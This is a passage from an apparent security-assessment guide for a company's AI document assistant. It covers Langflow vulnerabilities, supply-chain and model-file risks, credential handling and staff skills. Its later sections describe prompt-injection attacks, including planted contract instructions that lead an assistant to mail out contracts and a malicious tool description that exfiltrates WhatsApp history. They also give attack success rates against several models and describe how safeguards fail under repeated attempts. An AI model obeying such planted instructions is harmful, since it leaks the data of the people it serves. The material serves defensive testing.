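- NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* covers a function for checking users' code. Anyone could send it code without logging in, and the server would run it. The developers put a login in front of the function.
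- NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* describes loose rules about which websites could send requests to Langflow. A malicious web page could obtain the login tokens of a Langflow user who visited it, and then run code as that user.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* concerns public workflows, which strangers are meant to be able to run without a login. Langflow also accepted a replacement workflow from the stranger and ran any code in it.
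- NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* returns to the code-checking function. In a default installation, an automatic login gave administrator rights to anyone on the network who asked, so the login that the developers had added in 2025 kept nobody out.

Each entry also shows when the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it.

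| Flaw | Published by NVD | On CISA's list | Agencies' deadline | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | before 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 5 December 2025 | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | up to 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 20 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | before 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 17 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 |

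The agencies had 21 days for the first flaw and three for the last. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog once it has evidence of exploitation, which can come long after publication. For CVE-2025-34291, the gap was 167 days.

NCSC-IE says a Langflow vulnerability exposed thousands of installations in January 2025, but it cites CVE-2026-33017. That number was not reserved until 17 March 2026, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026). NCSC-IE may have meant CVE-2025-3248, but NVD published that one in April 2025, so January is wrong for both.

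Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the best evidence of how quickly attackers moved. Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on running systems, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the public advisory on 17 March. The first attack arrived 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig knew of no published attack code, so the attackers seem to have worked from the advisory's description alone. About five hours later, one of them was copying the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and keys.

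The servers Sysdig watched were its own decoys, although its headline refers to compromised AI pipelines. It counted six attacking addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical requests within 35 minutes and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. Even two attackers in 48 hours make slow patching unsafe. Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days.

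An update might not have been available in time anyway. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates version 1.9.0, the first that NVD treats as fixed, to 14 April. If that is right, the finished release came six days after the agencies' deadline, and the agencies would have had to restrict access to the vulnerable function or switch Langflow off. The CVE record also links to version 1.8.2 as a patch, but NVD lists that version as vulnerable, so an assessor who followed the link could have marked a vulnerable server as safe.

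CrowdSec focuses on a different Langflow flaw, in the function that delivers users' profile pictures. Strangers could use it to read any file that Langflow could open, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens, which will keep working after the company installs the fixed version unless it also replaces the key. The assessor should therefore ask when the company updated Langflow and when it replaced the key. CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses try to exploit this flaw between 19 and 31 August 2026. As of 27 August, CISA's list included six other Langflow flaws but not this one.

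Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on another flaw on 1 September. Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026) lists four flaws that IBM announced on 28 October. Two score 9.8 on CVSS and can be exploited without an account, and every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 is affected. IBM offered no workaround, so owners had to move to version 1.13.0, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) also reported. A company that installed the latest release, version 1.11.5, in late August was vulnerable again two months later.

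Given this record, the assessor should assume that another such flaw will turn up. She still checks the version but spends more of her time on what an intruder would gain from the server. If Langflow sits behind a gateway with its own login, holds only a few keys with limited permissions and can't contact most of the internet, the next flaw will probably do little damage.

### Document stores

The assessor checks who can read the store without going through the assistant, and whether the store records who was allowed to open each original file. In a sound set-up, the assistant retrieves passages only from files that the employee asking the question is allowed to open.

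The program that copies files into the store often runs under an account that can read everything, and the store then discards the original permissions. A payroll file that five people could open becomes searchable by the whole company. To test this, the assessor can have someone in the legal department save a note containing an invented code word in a restricted folder, wait for the next copying run, and ask the assistant about the code word from a purchasing department account.

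She also looks at the store's backups and any copies developers made for testing. These contain the same contracts as the live store and usually have weaker protection.

### Pipelines and dependencies

A pipeline is a chain of programs that automatically collects data, trains or adapts a model, builds the surrounding software and puts the result into use. A company that rents its model still has a pipeline if it updates its orchestration software automatically. The assessor asks who can change the pipeline's instructions, what data it accepts and which credentials it holds. Ideally, a second person approves each change, and the credentials expire soon after each run. In many companies, any developer can edit the instructions, and the pipeline holds a permanent key to the live system. An intruder who gets into one developer's laptop can then send malicious code to the live system as a routine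 update.

Pipelines also include other people's code. Programmers download ready-made packages, called dependencies, from public repositories such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package can require others, so a small AI project may install hundreds of packages that nobody on the team chose. Almost anyone can publish a package, and some packages run code as soon as a developer installs them, with access to any keys on the developer's machine.

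In a 2025 example from NCSC-IE, attackers linked to the Lazarus Group, which the agency describes as state-aligned, published a coordinated set of malicious packages on npm and PyPI. They posed as recruiters and gave developers coding tasks that required the packages. A developer who did such a task on a work laptop could have exposed the company's keys, and would be unlikely to report it because that would mean admitting to looking for another job.

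The usual defence is a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. If someone swaps the package, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. Some companies also let developers install only from an internal collection of approved packages. The assessor checks that the lock file exists and that the pipeline uses it, since some installation commands bypass it or update it without warning.

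A lock file doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the developer first added it. One remedy is to wait a week or two before accepting new releases, in the hope that others will discover any malicious ones. This delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, such as those for the Langflow flaws, so the company needs a way to let them through early.

### Software and model inventories

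When a flaw becomes public, the company needs to know quickly whether it uses the affected component. It can check a software bill of materials, which lists every package in a program and its version. Suppliers increasingly provide one, but the assessor should generate her own from the running container and compare the two, because the supplier's list may describe an earlier build.

Models need similar records. Besides the version and supplier, a useful entry includes the hash and format of the model's files, the model it was adapted from and the data used to adapt it. The last two items matter when somebody discovers a problem in a widely used model, since the company may be running a model adapted from it under another name. In practice, the entry is often only a name, such as "contracts-model-final-2", which nobody can interpret once the engineer who understood it has left.

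### Model files

Some model file formats, such as safetensors, store only the model's numerical weights and a description of their layout. Others also store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. The best known of these is pickle, a general format for saving Python objects. A program that loads a pickle file follows its instructions, which can include calls to other functions. A malicious file can therefore take over the machine while it loads, before anyone runs the model.

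A model in a safe file format can still be a risk, because some models come with their own code and inference servers often have an option to run it. An engineer who turns the option on to get one model working may leave it on for all the others. The assessor checks whether the option is on, checks the format of every model file, and looks for old pickle files that a forgotten program still loads.

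The NSA advises companies to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure development area before running it in their normal environment. If the model comes only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it to a safer format there, on a machine with no credentials and no connection to important systems. Under deadline pressure, the most common shortcut is to download a popular model directly to the live server.

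Once a model is in use, the company has to make sure nobody changes it. NSA recommends recording hashes and using digital signatures. A hash shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded the hash, and a signature also ties the file to the holder of a particular secret key. The assessor calculates the hash of the weights on the live server and compares it with the hash in the approval record. She also checks where the company keeps that record. If it is in the same folder as the weights, an intruder can replace both, so NSA wants the hashes in a separate vault.

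A matching hash shows that the company has a faithful copy of the publisher's model, but the model could still be harmful if the publisher poisoned the training data. The check detects changes only in what it covers, so the company should include the settings and standing instructions, which are easier to edit than the weights.

The NSA also recommends strict protection against theft, which includes keeping the weights in isolated storage and requiring two people for access. How much of this protection the company needs depends on the model. Anyone can download a public model, so a thief gains nothing by copying it, though tampering is still a danger. A model that the company trained on its own contracts may reveal parts of them, so it should have the stricter protection.

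### Credentials and cloud accounts

The document assistant needs credentials for the model vendor, the document store and the mail system. The orchestration software usually stores all of them, which is convenient for administrators but also lets an intruder find them in one place. The attackers on Sysdig's decoys searched for these credentials. Sysdig notes that Langflow servers commonly hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database connections. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes a later campaign, observed by Sysdig, in which the attacker used stolen Amazon keys to explore the cloud account, possibly to run AI models at the owner's expense.

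The assessor lists the credentials and records where each one is stored, what it gives access to, which program uses it and when someone last replaced it. NCSC-IE calls credential sprawl common, and she will find keys in settings files, program code, logs and old chat messages. The worst usually date from the trial period, when someone gave the assistant full access to avoid errors and meant to reduce it later. She also looks for example keys from the manual, like the one Wiz tried on LiteLLM gateways.

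Each program should have its own credentials, with permission to do only what it needs. The mail credential should let the assistant send from one address but not read any inbox. A secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and supplies them on request, can replace them regularly and record each request. However, the orchestration software must still be able to fetch its credentials, so an intruder who controls it can fetch them too. Short-lived credentials at least expire, and the record shows which ones to cancel.

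In the cloud account, the assessor looks for storage that the public can read, administrators without a second login step, and activity logs that someone has switched off to save money. She also checks whether test and live systems have separate accounts, and whether there is a spending alarm, since an unexpected bill may be the first sign that a stranger is using the company's GPUs. With permission, she can use the assistant's cloud credential to try to open something unrelated, such as the payroll database. This test takes a few minutes, and a manager will find the result more convincing than a long list of permission settings.

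### What automated scanners miss

Assessors rely on scanners for much of this work because no one can check hundreds of packages and settings by hand. A vulnerability scanner compares installed versions with a catalogue of known flaws, so it misses flaws that the catalogue doesn't yet list. The first attack on Sysdig's decoys came about 37 hours before the CVE record for that flaw appeared, and a scanner that relied on CVE records would have missed it during that time.

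Configuration scanners check settings against a list of safe values, but programs do not always enforce their settings. Langflow has a setting that forbids users to add their own components. NVD's *CVE-2026-9135 Detail* describes how an attacker could bypass it by putting code outside a component's main source code, which was the only part Langflow checked. A scanner would still have found the setting correct. Human approval steps can fail in the same way. *CVE-2026-9196* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that Langflow's built-in assistant checked model-written code by running it before the user had approved it. An auditor would have found an approval button, even though the code ran before anyone pressed it.

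Model file scanners look for dangerous instructions without loading the file. NSA recommends them "if and when available", but they are not fully reliable. An attacker can hide an instruction behind a function that looks harmless, or pack the file in a way that the scanner can't read but the inference server can. Legitimate models sometimes use unusual functions too, which can trigger false alarms, and engineers who see one every week soon start to ignore the warnings. These scanners can't detect poisoning, because a poisoned model's weights are ordinary numbers.

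The assessor can test the company's scanners by planting problems for them to find. On a test machine, she installs an outdated library with a known flaw, saves a dummy key in a settings file and adds a harmless model file that prints a message when it loads. She then checks whether the scanners find all three and whether anyone opens the alerts. If the scanners miss one, the company learns that a clean report doesn't rule out that kind of problem. If nobody opens the alerts, staff could overlook a real problem even when the scanners detect it.

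## Testing the model and the tools it can use

Even if the company fixes everything the assessor found on its servers, so that the inference server requires a login, the firewall blocks what it should, and every key has an owner, a supplier could still send a contract containing a hidden instruction to the company's AI assistant. If purchasing files the contract and a colleague later asks the assistant about it, the assistant may follow the instruction.

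*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, explains that this can happen because developers generally have to combine their trusted instructions with emails, files and web pages in a single input. The model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to read, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The harm depends on the model's permissions. An assistant that can only answer questions might give the wrong notice period, while one that can search every contract and send email might send the contracts to the supplier.

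EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked in much the same way. Mail servers are meant to accept email, and Copilot was meant to have access to both the attacker's message and the private information it would have leaked, so a port scan or password check would have found nothing wrong.

Testing the model draws on all four areas of the assessment. The assessor needs to know who approves new documents (process), which outsiders can get text to the assistant and where the assistant can send text (network), what its stored credentials allow (infrastructure), and whether anyone would notice a strange action (expertise). In Sandia's workflow, this test is part of the strand on model attacks.

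### Planning and running the test

The assessor starts by listing everything the model reads and who can write it. For the document assistant, the list might look like this:

| What the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The question | Any employee |
| Passages from the document store | Employees who add files, and the suppliers and customers who wrote them |
| Incoming mail, if connected | Anyone who knows the address |
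| Standing instructions | The developers |
| Descriptions of the connected tools | Whoever runs each tool |

People tend to overlook tool descriptions. A model chooses between tools by reading a short description of each, and someone else may be able to change that description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The researchers connected an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a malicious one described as a source of daily random facts. The malicious tool later changed its own description, which led the assistant to misuse the WhatsApp tool and send the user's message history to an attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval of the malicious one would not have helped. An assessor can check for such changes by saving a copy of each tool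 description and comparing it with later versions.

Next, she lists what the assistant can do, using its live permissions rather than the design document. She includes actions that people don't usually think of as tools, such as putting a web image in an answer.

She then chooses the harmful outcomes to test, based on the concerns the stakeholders rated at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a public competition whose scenarios cover leaks of private data, destruction of data, takeover of systems and unintended payments. For the document assistant, she might choose a leaked acquisition contract, a false notice sent to the cleaning contractor and a misstatement of a contract's terms.

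Testing each outcome separately is important because attack success rates can vary widely between outcomes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on documents with planted instructions and found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, obeyed instructions to override its task in 30% of trials but falsified information in 100%. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only 10.7% of the time on average. Four kinds of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one other kind must have succeeded more than 10.7% of the time.

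The tester now writes the test instructions and places them where an attacker could. The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, because it allowed planted text only in places an outsider might plausibly control, such as a product review, a comment in program code or an advertisement on a web page. A test that plants text in the developers' standing instructions would succeed easily but would be poor evidence of what an outsider could do. The surrounding document should look normal, so the tester might take a real contract, replace the names and prices with invented ones, and add one paragraph containing the instructions. The tester asks for a harmless action that uses the same permissions as the real harm, such as emailing a dummy file to an address the tester owns.

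The tester checks the mail log and the record of tool calls to judge whether an attack has worked, because the assistant's answer is poor evidence of what it did. In most scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

The tester also runs the same questions with clean documents, which contain no planted text. If the assistant still sends mail to the wrong person, something other than planted text is causing the error. After a repair, the tester repeats the clean runs to check that the assistant can still do its job, since a developer can stop every attack by making it refuse to read contracts.

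Finally, the assessor repeats each trial and records how often it succeeded and what the consequence would have been. An odd phrase in 60 out of 100 answers may matter less than two contracts mailed to a stranger. She later combines these results with the other findings and ranks them all.

### Describing the attack in NIST's terms

NIST's November 2026 draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), gives assessors a common vocabulary for describing what they tested. It arranges attacks in a hierarchy by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

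An assessor could use those headings to describe the supplier's contract as an attack on an agent built on a language model, carried out while the system is in use. The attacker wants confidential information and tries to get it by making the agent send mail. He can only place one document in the store. He may know only that the company uses an assistant, and he doesn't need access to the weights. If he worked for the model's vendor and could alter the training data, almost all of this description would change, and so would the defences.

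According to NIST slides, the previous edition, from March 2025, already covered agents, direct and indirect prompt injection, and attacks through suppliers. It also introduced an index so that people could refer precisely to a particular attack or defence. NIST announced that the new draft has a second index for attacks on agents. An assessor can cite the index entry and the draft version in her report, because entries may change before NIST finishes the draft.

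These headings describe the attacker and the attack. The assessor still has to add what this company's assistant could do if the attack worked, because the same planted contract causes a minor nuisance at one company and a serious leak at another.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester plants a file, runs 100 independent trials and sees no successes. To find out how high the true success rate could reasonably be, she looks for the rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

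(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving 1% for 300 trials. The bound is high when there are few trials. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula and gives 8.8% for no successes in 40 runs.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

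1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

So the attacker has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. By the same calculation, a tester who runs 100 trials has a 37% chance of seeing no successes and could miss the attack. She needs about 300 trials to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

Both calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another, which often isn't true in practice. Suppose a tester has ten planted files, one of which always works and nine of which never do. A file picked at random works 10% of the time, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 tries. But an attacker who sends the same useless file 100 times will fail every time.

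Results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show this effect. Very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

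An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with up to 64 attempts that the attacker could adapt. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed attack worked on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on 27% of tasks, which is far too low, because the adapted attacks succeeded on 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, which is far too high, because the adapted attacks succeeded on 31%.

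An agent that remembers earlier conversations may also carry text from one trial into the next, so the tester should reset it each time. If a vendor updates the model partway through, the trials before and after the update are separate tests. Running one planted file 100 times gives an upper bound only for that file, with that model and those settings. The tester can infer very little from those runs about a file with different wording, so a tester with time for 300 trials will usually learn more from 30 different files than from one.

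### NIST's tests of January 2025

CAISI's tests show how much the choice of attack matters. The centre tested agents running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. At the time, this was among the best models at resisting such attacks in AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each trial, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across planted text meant to make it do something else.

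CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding attacks that could cause more serious harm. The new attacks were designed to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out large amounts of a user's data, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. All three kinds of attack frequently succeeded.

The centre then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model. The testers designed the attacks on a random selection of tasks in the office workspace and measured them on other tasks from the same setting, so an attack could not score well by working only on the tasks used to design it. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

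A company that tested the model only with existing attacks would have concluded that it was fairly safe. The model resisted those attacks much better than its previous version had, but real attackers can use new ones.

CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks individually. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script succeeded often and would let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. A more elaborate theft and ransom of files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

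These figures come from simulated tests of one model that is now two years old, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for a current assistant. The gap between 11% and 81% is more relevant today, because the same gap keeps appearing with newer models.

### Results on newer models

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to break 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including those made while trying out ideas. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer who sees only the 0.5% could mistake it for the share of situations in which the model is unsafe.

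Participants could see the whole conversation before planting their text and knew which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know, but each attack had only one turn to work. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models but poor predictors of how often a real company will suffer an attack.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten the weakest open model worked on Opus 4.5. A company can therefore gain little confidence from a tool that replays attacks developed against weak models, and many vendors of commercial testing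 tools don't disclose where their attacks came from.

Later results look much better, but they don't rule out successful attacks. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attack succeeds would still be about 2.3%, and an attacker would look for scenarios outside the sample.

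In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models against AI attackers in 100 simulated scenarios. Google's Gemini models were tested without the company's external defences. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66 when it had up to 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario.

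The success of attacks depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. With 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon. All 13 successes came when Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself. If the researchers had tested with only older models, they would have reported no successful attacks. Test results can therefore go out of date even if the company changes nothing, because attackers get better models.

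Kurakin and colleagues asked the attacker to trigger a random action unrelated to the user's task, and most of these actions were harmless. This measures whether a model follows planted instructions, without giving it credit for recognising that an action is dangerous. A model might refuse more often if told to steal files, so the measure is stricter than most. It is still relevant because an attacker can build a harmful result from several steps that each look innocent.

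The table brings together results for models tested with repeated attempts. The tests differ too much to rank the models by these results.

| Model | Source and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++*, web browsing | up to 64 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++*, web browsing | up to 64 | 65% |
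| Claude Opus 5 | The Decoder, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues, simulated tools | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the agent operates a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A vendor's figure for coding is therefore almost no use to the company with the document assistant, and its assessor has to run her own tests.

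### Training the model or limiting what it can do

When a test attack succeeds, the company can look for a model that resists better or limit what the assistant is able to do. Developers try to make models more resistant by training them to ignore instructions in the material they read. The company can limit the assistant through permissions and design, and can do much of this without the vendor's help.

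Training has made models much better at resisting attacks. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted an attacker with 150 tries in 3 scenarios out of 100, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted the same attacker in 87, though the two models also differ in size and ability. Anthropic reported that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 on prompt injection. A company that rents its model gets such improvements by switching to a new version, without removing features its staff like.

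A better-trained model also protects against harms that permissions can't prevent. Some attacks only change the answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was to alter the answer and 8% of tasks where the goal was to change something in an application. If a planted sentence makes the document assistant misstate a notice period, removing its mail tool won't prevent the error. Other attacks use a permission that can't be removed because the agent needs it for its normal work. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attack made an assistant that sorts email mark an urgent message as read.

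One reason to limit what the assistant can do is that no amount of training has brought a determined attacker's success rate to zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Small improvements also help less than they seem to when an attacker can keep trying. Halving the success rate from 2% to 1% reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries only from 87% to 63%. But if the assistant has no way to send mail, an attacker can't make it do so with any prompt.

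A limit on what a model can do is also much easier to test than the model's resistance. The assessor can read the permission, try the forbidden action a few times and be fairly confident of the result. Testing resistance takes hundreds of trials, and the results can't be relied on after the next update. This is a strong argument for limits at an ordinary company, which has no influence over how its vendor trains a model.

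Each limit removes something that somebody wanted, so staff will ask for exceptions, and limits tend to weaken over time. Asking a person to approve every action works badly once people get used to clicking "yes". Better designs keep most of the system's usefulness. Dziemian and colleagues recommend isolating untrusted text from the part of the system that decides what to do. For example, ordinary software could take the contractor's address from the company's supplier records before the model reads the contract. A sentence planted in the contract might then spoil the wording of a notice, but it couldn't redirect the notice to a stranger.

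Filters outside the model, which check inputs for planted instructions or outputs for suspicious actions, also help somewhat. Anthropic tested its browser agents with an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. With the improved safeguards, attacks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded 2.4% of the time, less often than on Opus 4.5 without safeguards. But filters can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In VentureBeat's figures for the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

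Researchers on both sides of the testing mostly agree that companies need more than one of these defences. Kurakin and colleagues, who work for a model developer, conclude that hardening the model alone is probably not enough. When time and money are short, the order in which a company adds defences still matters. For the document assistant, the company should first restrict which contracts each employee's questions can reach and where mail can go, because this limits the worst losses whichever model it rents. It can then choose a more resistant model to reduce wrong answers, and have a lawyer check any notice that would be expensive to get wrong. After each change, the tester reruns the attacks that worked before and tries new ones.

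## Assessing staff expertise

After every change to the document assistant, someone has to rerun the attacks and interpret the results. If only one data scientist at the company can do this and she leaves, the assistant will work as before, but nobody will be able to tell whether the next model version is easier to manipulate.

Missing knowledge is a vulnerability when the deployment needs a task done and nobody can do it. A task that only one person can do is also a vulnerability, because that person may be ill, asleep or in another job when the company needs them. Many other gaps in knowledge are harmless. An administrator doesn't need to be able to explain how a language model works if he can do everything the system requires of him, but not knowing how to replace Langflow's signing key after a theft would be a finding.

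One person may be enough for tasks that aren't urgent. Someone who works eight hours a day for 220 days a year is at work for 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 20% of the time. That is plenty for reviewing accounts each month, but far too little for stopping an agent that is sending contracts to a stranger.

### Listing the tasks and testing the cover

The assessor starts by listing the security tasks that the deployment requires, most of which she will have come across while tracing processes and checking servers. Each entry should name an action and, where speed matters, a time limit. Almost anyone in IT could claim to cover "credential management", so she should write a task she can test, such as "revoke the assistant's mail credential within 30 minutes".

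Published role descriptions can help an assessor spot tasks she has missed. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (SANS, 2026), a survey report from a security training company, found that 56% of organisations use the American NICE framework or its European counterpart, ECSF, to define security roles. Roles in AI security are less settled. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2, which certifies security professionals, set up a coalition in October to map careers in the field. A job description shows what the company hired someone to do, which may differ from what that person can do.

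She then asks the manager and the staff separately who could carry out each task today. People count as cover only if they have both the knowledge and the access. A developer who knows how to switch off the mail tool but lacks the administrator password can't help on a Sunday night. An outside provider counts if the contract requires a fast enough response and someone has tested the emergency number.

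Interviews reveal the obvious gaps quickly. It helps to ask people to describe the last time they did the task, because a vague answer often means they never have. But many people don't know what their organisation can do. *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, reports on a poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security, privacy and related work. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. ISACA sells AI credentials, and some of the auditors it polled would never have to halt a system themselves. An exercise would have shown whether the 32% were right by measuring how long a halt took.

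For the exercise, the usual expert stays out of the room. Her deputy carries out the task on a test system, using only the written instructions, while the assessor times him and notes each point where he would have phoned the expert. There is rarely time to rehearse everything, so the assessor picks the tasks where a failure would cost most. The results for the company might look like this:

| Group | Task | Exercise | Cover |
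|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Judge whether a model update has weakened the assistant's resistance to attack | Rerun saved attacks on a test copy and explain the results | One person |
| Security staff | Recognise a prompt injection in the logs | Find a planted one in a day's logs | Nobody |
| System administrators | Cut the assistant off from mail and documents within 30 minutes | Do it on the test system without the usual administrator | Two people |
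| Managers | Decide whether to switch the assistant off | Take a phone call about an invented leak on a Saturday | One person |
| Ordinary users | Report a strange answer | Receive an answer with a harmless planted phrase | 1 of 12 reported it |

The assessor marks every task that nobody, or only one person, can cover. The gap among the security staff is a common one, since Musser and colleagues note that detecting some attacks on AI takes knowledge of machine learning or data science that many security teams lack. The company's logs will be of little use against prompt injections until someone there learns to recognise them.

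Hiring people with the missing skills is slow and often expensive. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries now list AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Training a colleague is usually quicker. The data scientist teaches the colleague, then watches them run the next round of tests. The company can also remove the need for a task, for example by disconnecting the mail tool so that nobody has to know how to stop the assistant from sending mail.

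The assessor should describe these findings as tasks that lack cover and leave names out of the main report. A document that identifies the only person who can stop the system would help an attacker, and staff will be less frank in the next assessment if their managers use the findings against them.

### What surveys of skills have found

*Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early study by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for the UK government, shows how little experience many organisations had that year. The researchers invited 17 organisations to take part and interviewed five clients of Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, and two outside experts. Some clients were unaware of AI in their operations and of the risks it brought, while the others recognised the risks but had nobody who could assess them. None of the clients had a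 response plan for AI incidents. Two were looking to start-ups for help but knew they couldn't judge whether the services worked, so they had turned to academics for advice.

Only one of the organisations, a large bank, had deployed AI other than standard products such as Microsoft's Copilot. Excluding those products looks unwise in hindsight, given the EchoLeak weakness in Copilot that became known the following year. The interviews are now dated, and five clients of one firm were not a representative sample of British business. But the second group's problem has persisted. In 2026, six of the 12 respondents to NCSC-IE's Irish survey named access to skilled staff as a difficulty.

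Larger surveys have similar findings, but the organisations behind them often have a commercial interest in the results. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) drew on its own online survey of 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces. ISC2 earns money from certifying such people. Respondents most often said their teams needed skills in AI (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%). A quarter said skills shortages had forced their organisations to put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles, and 24% blamed shortages for misconfigured systems.

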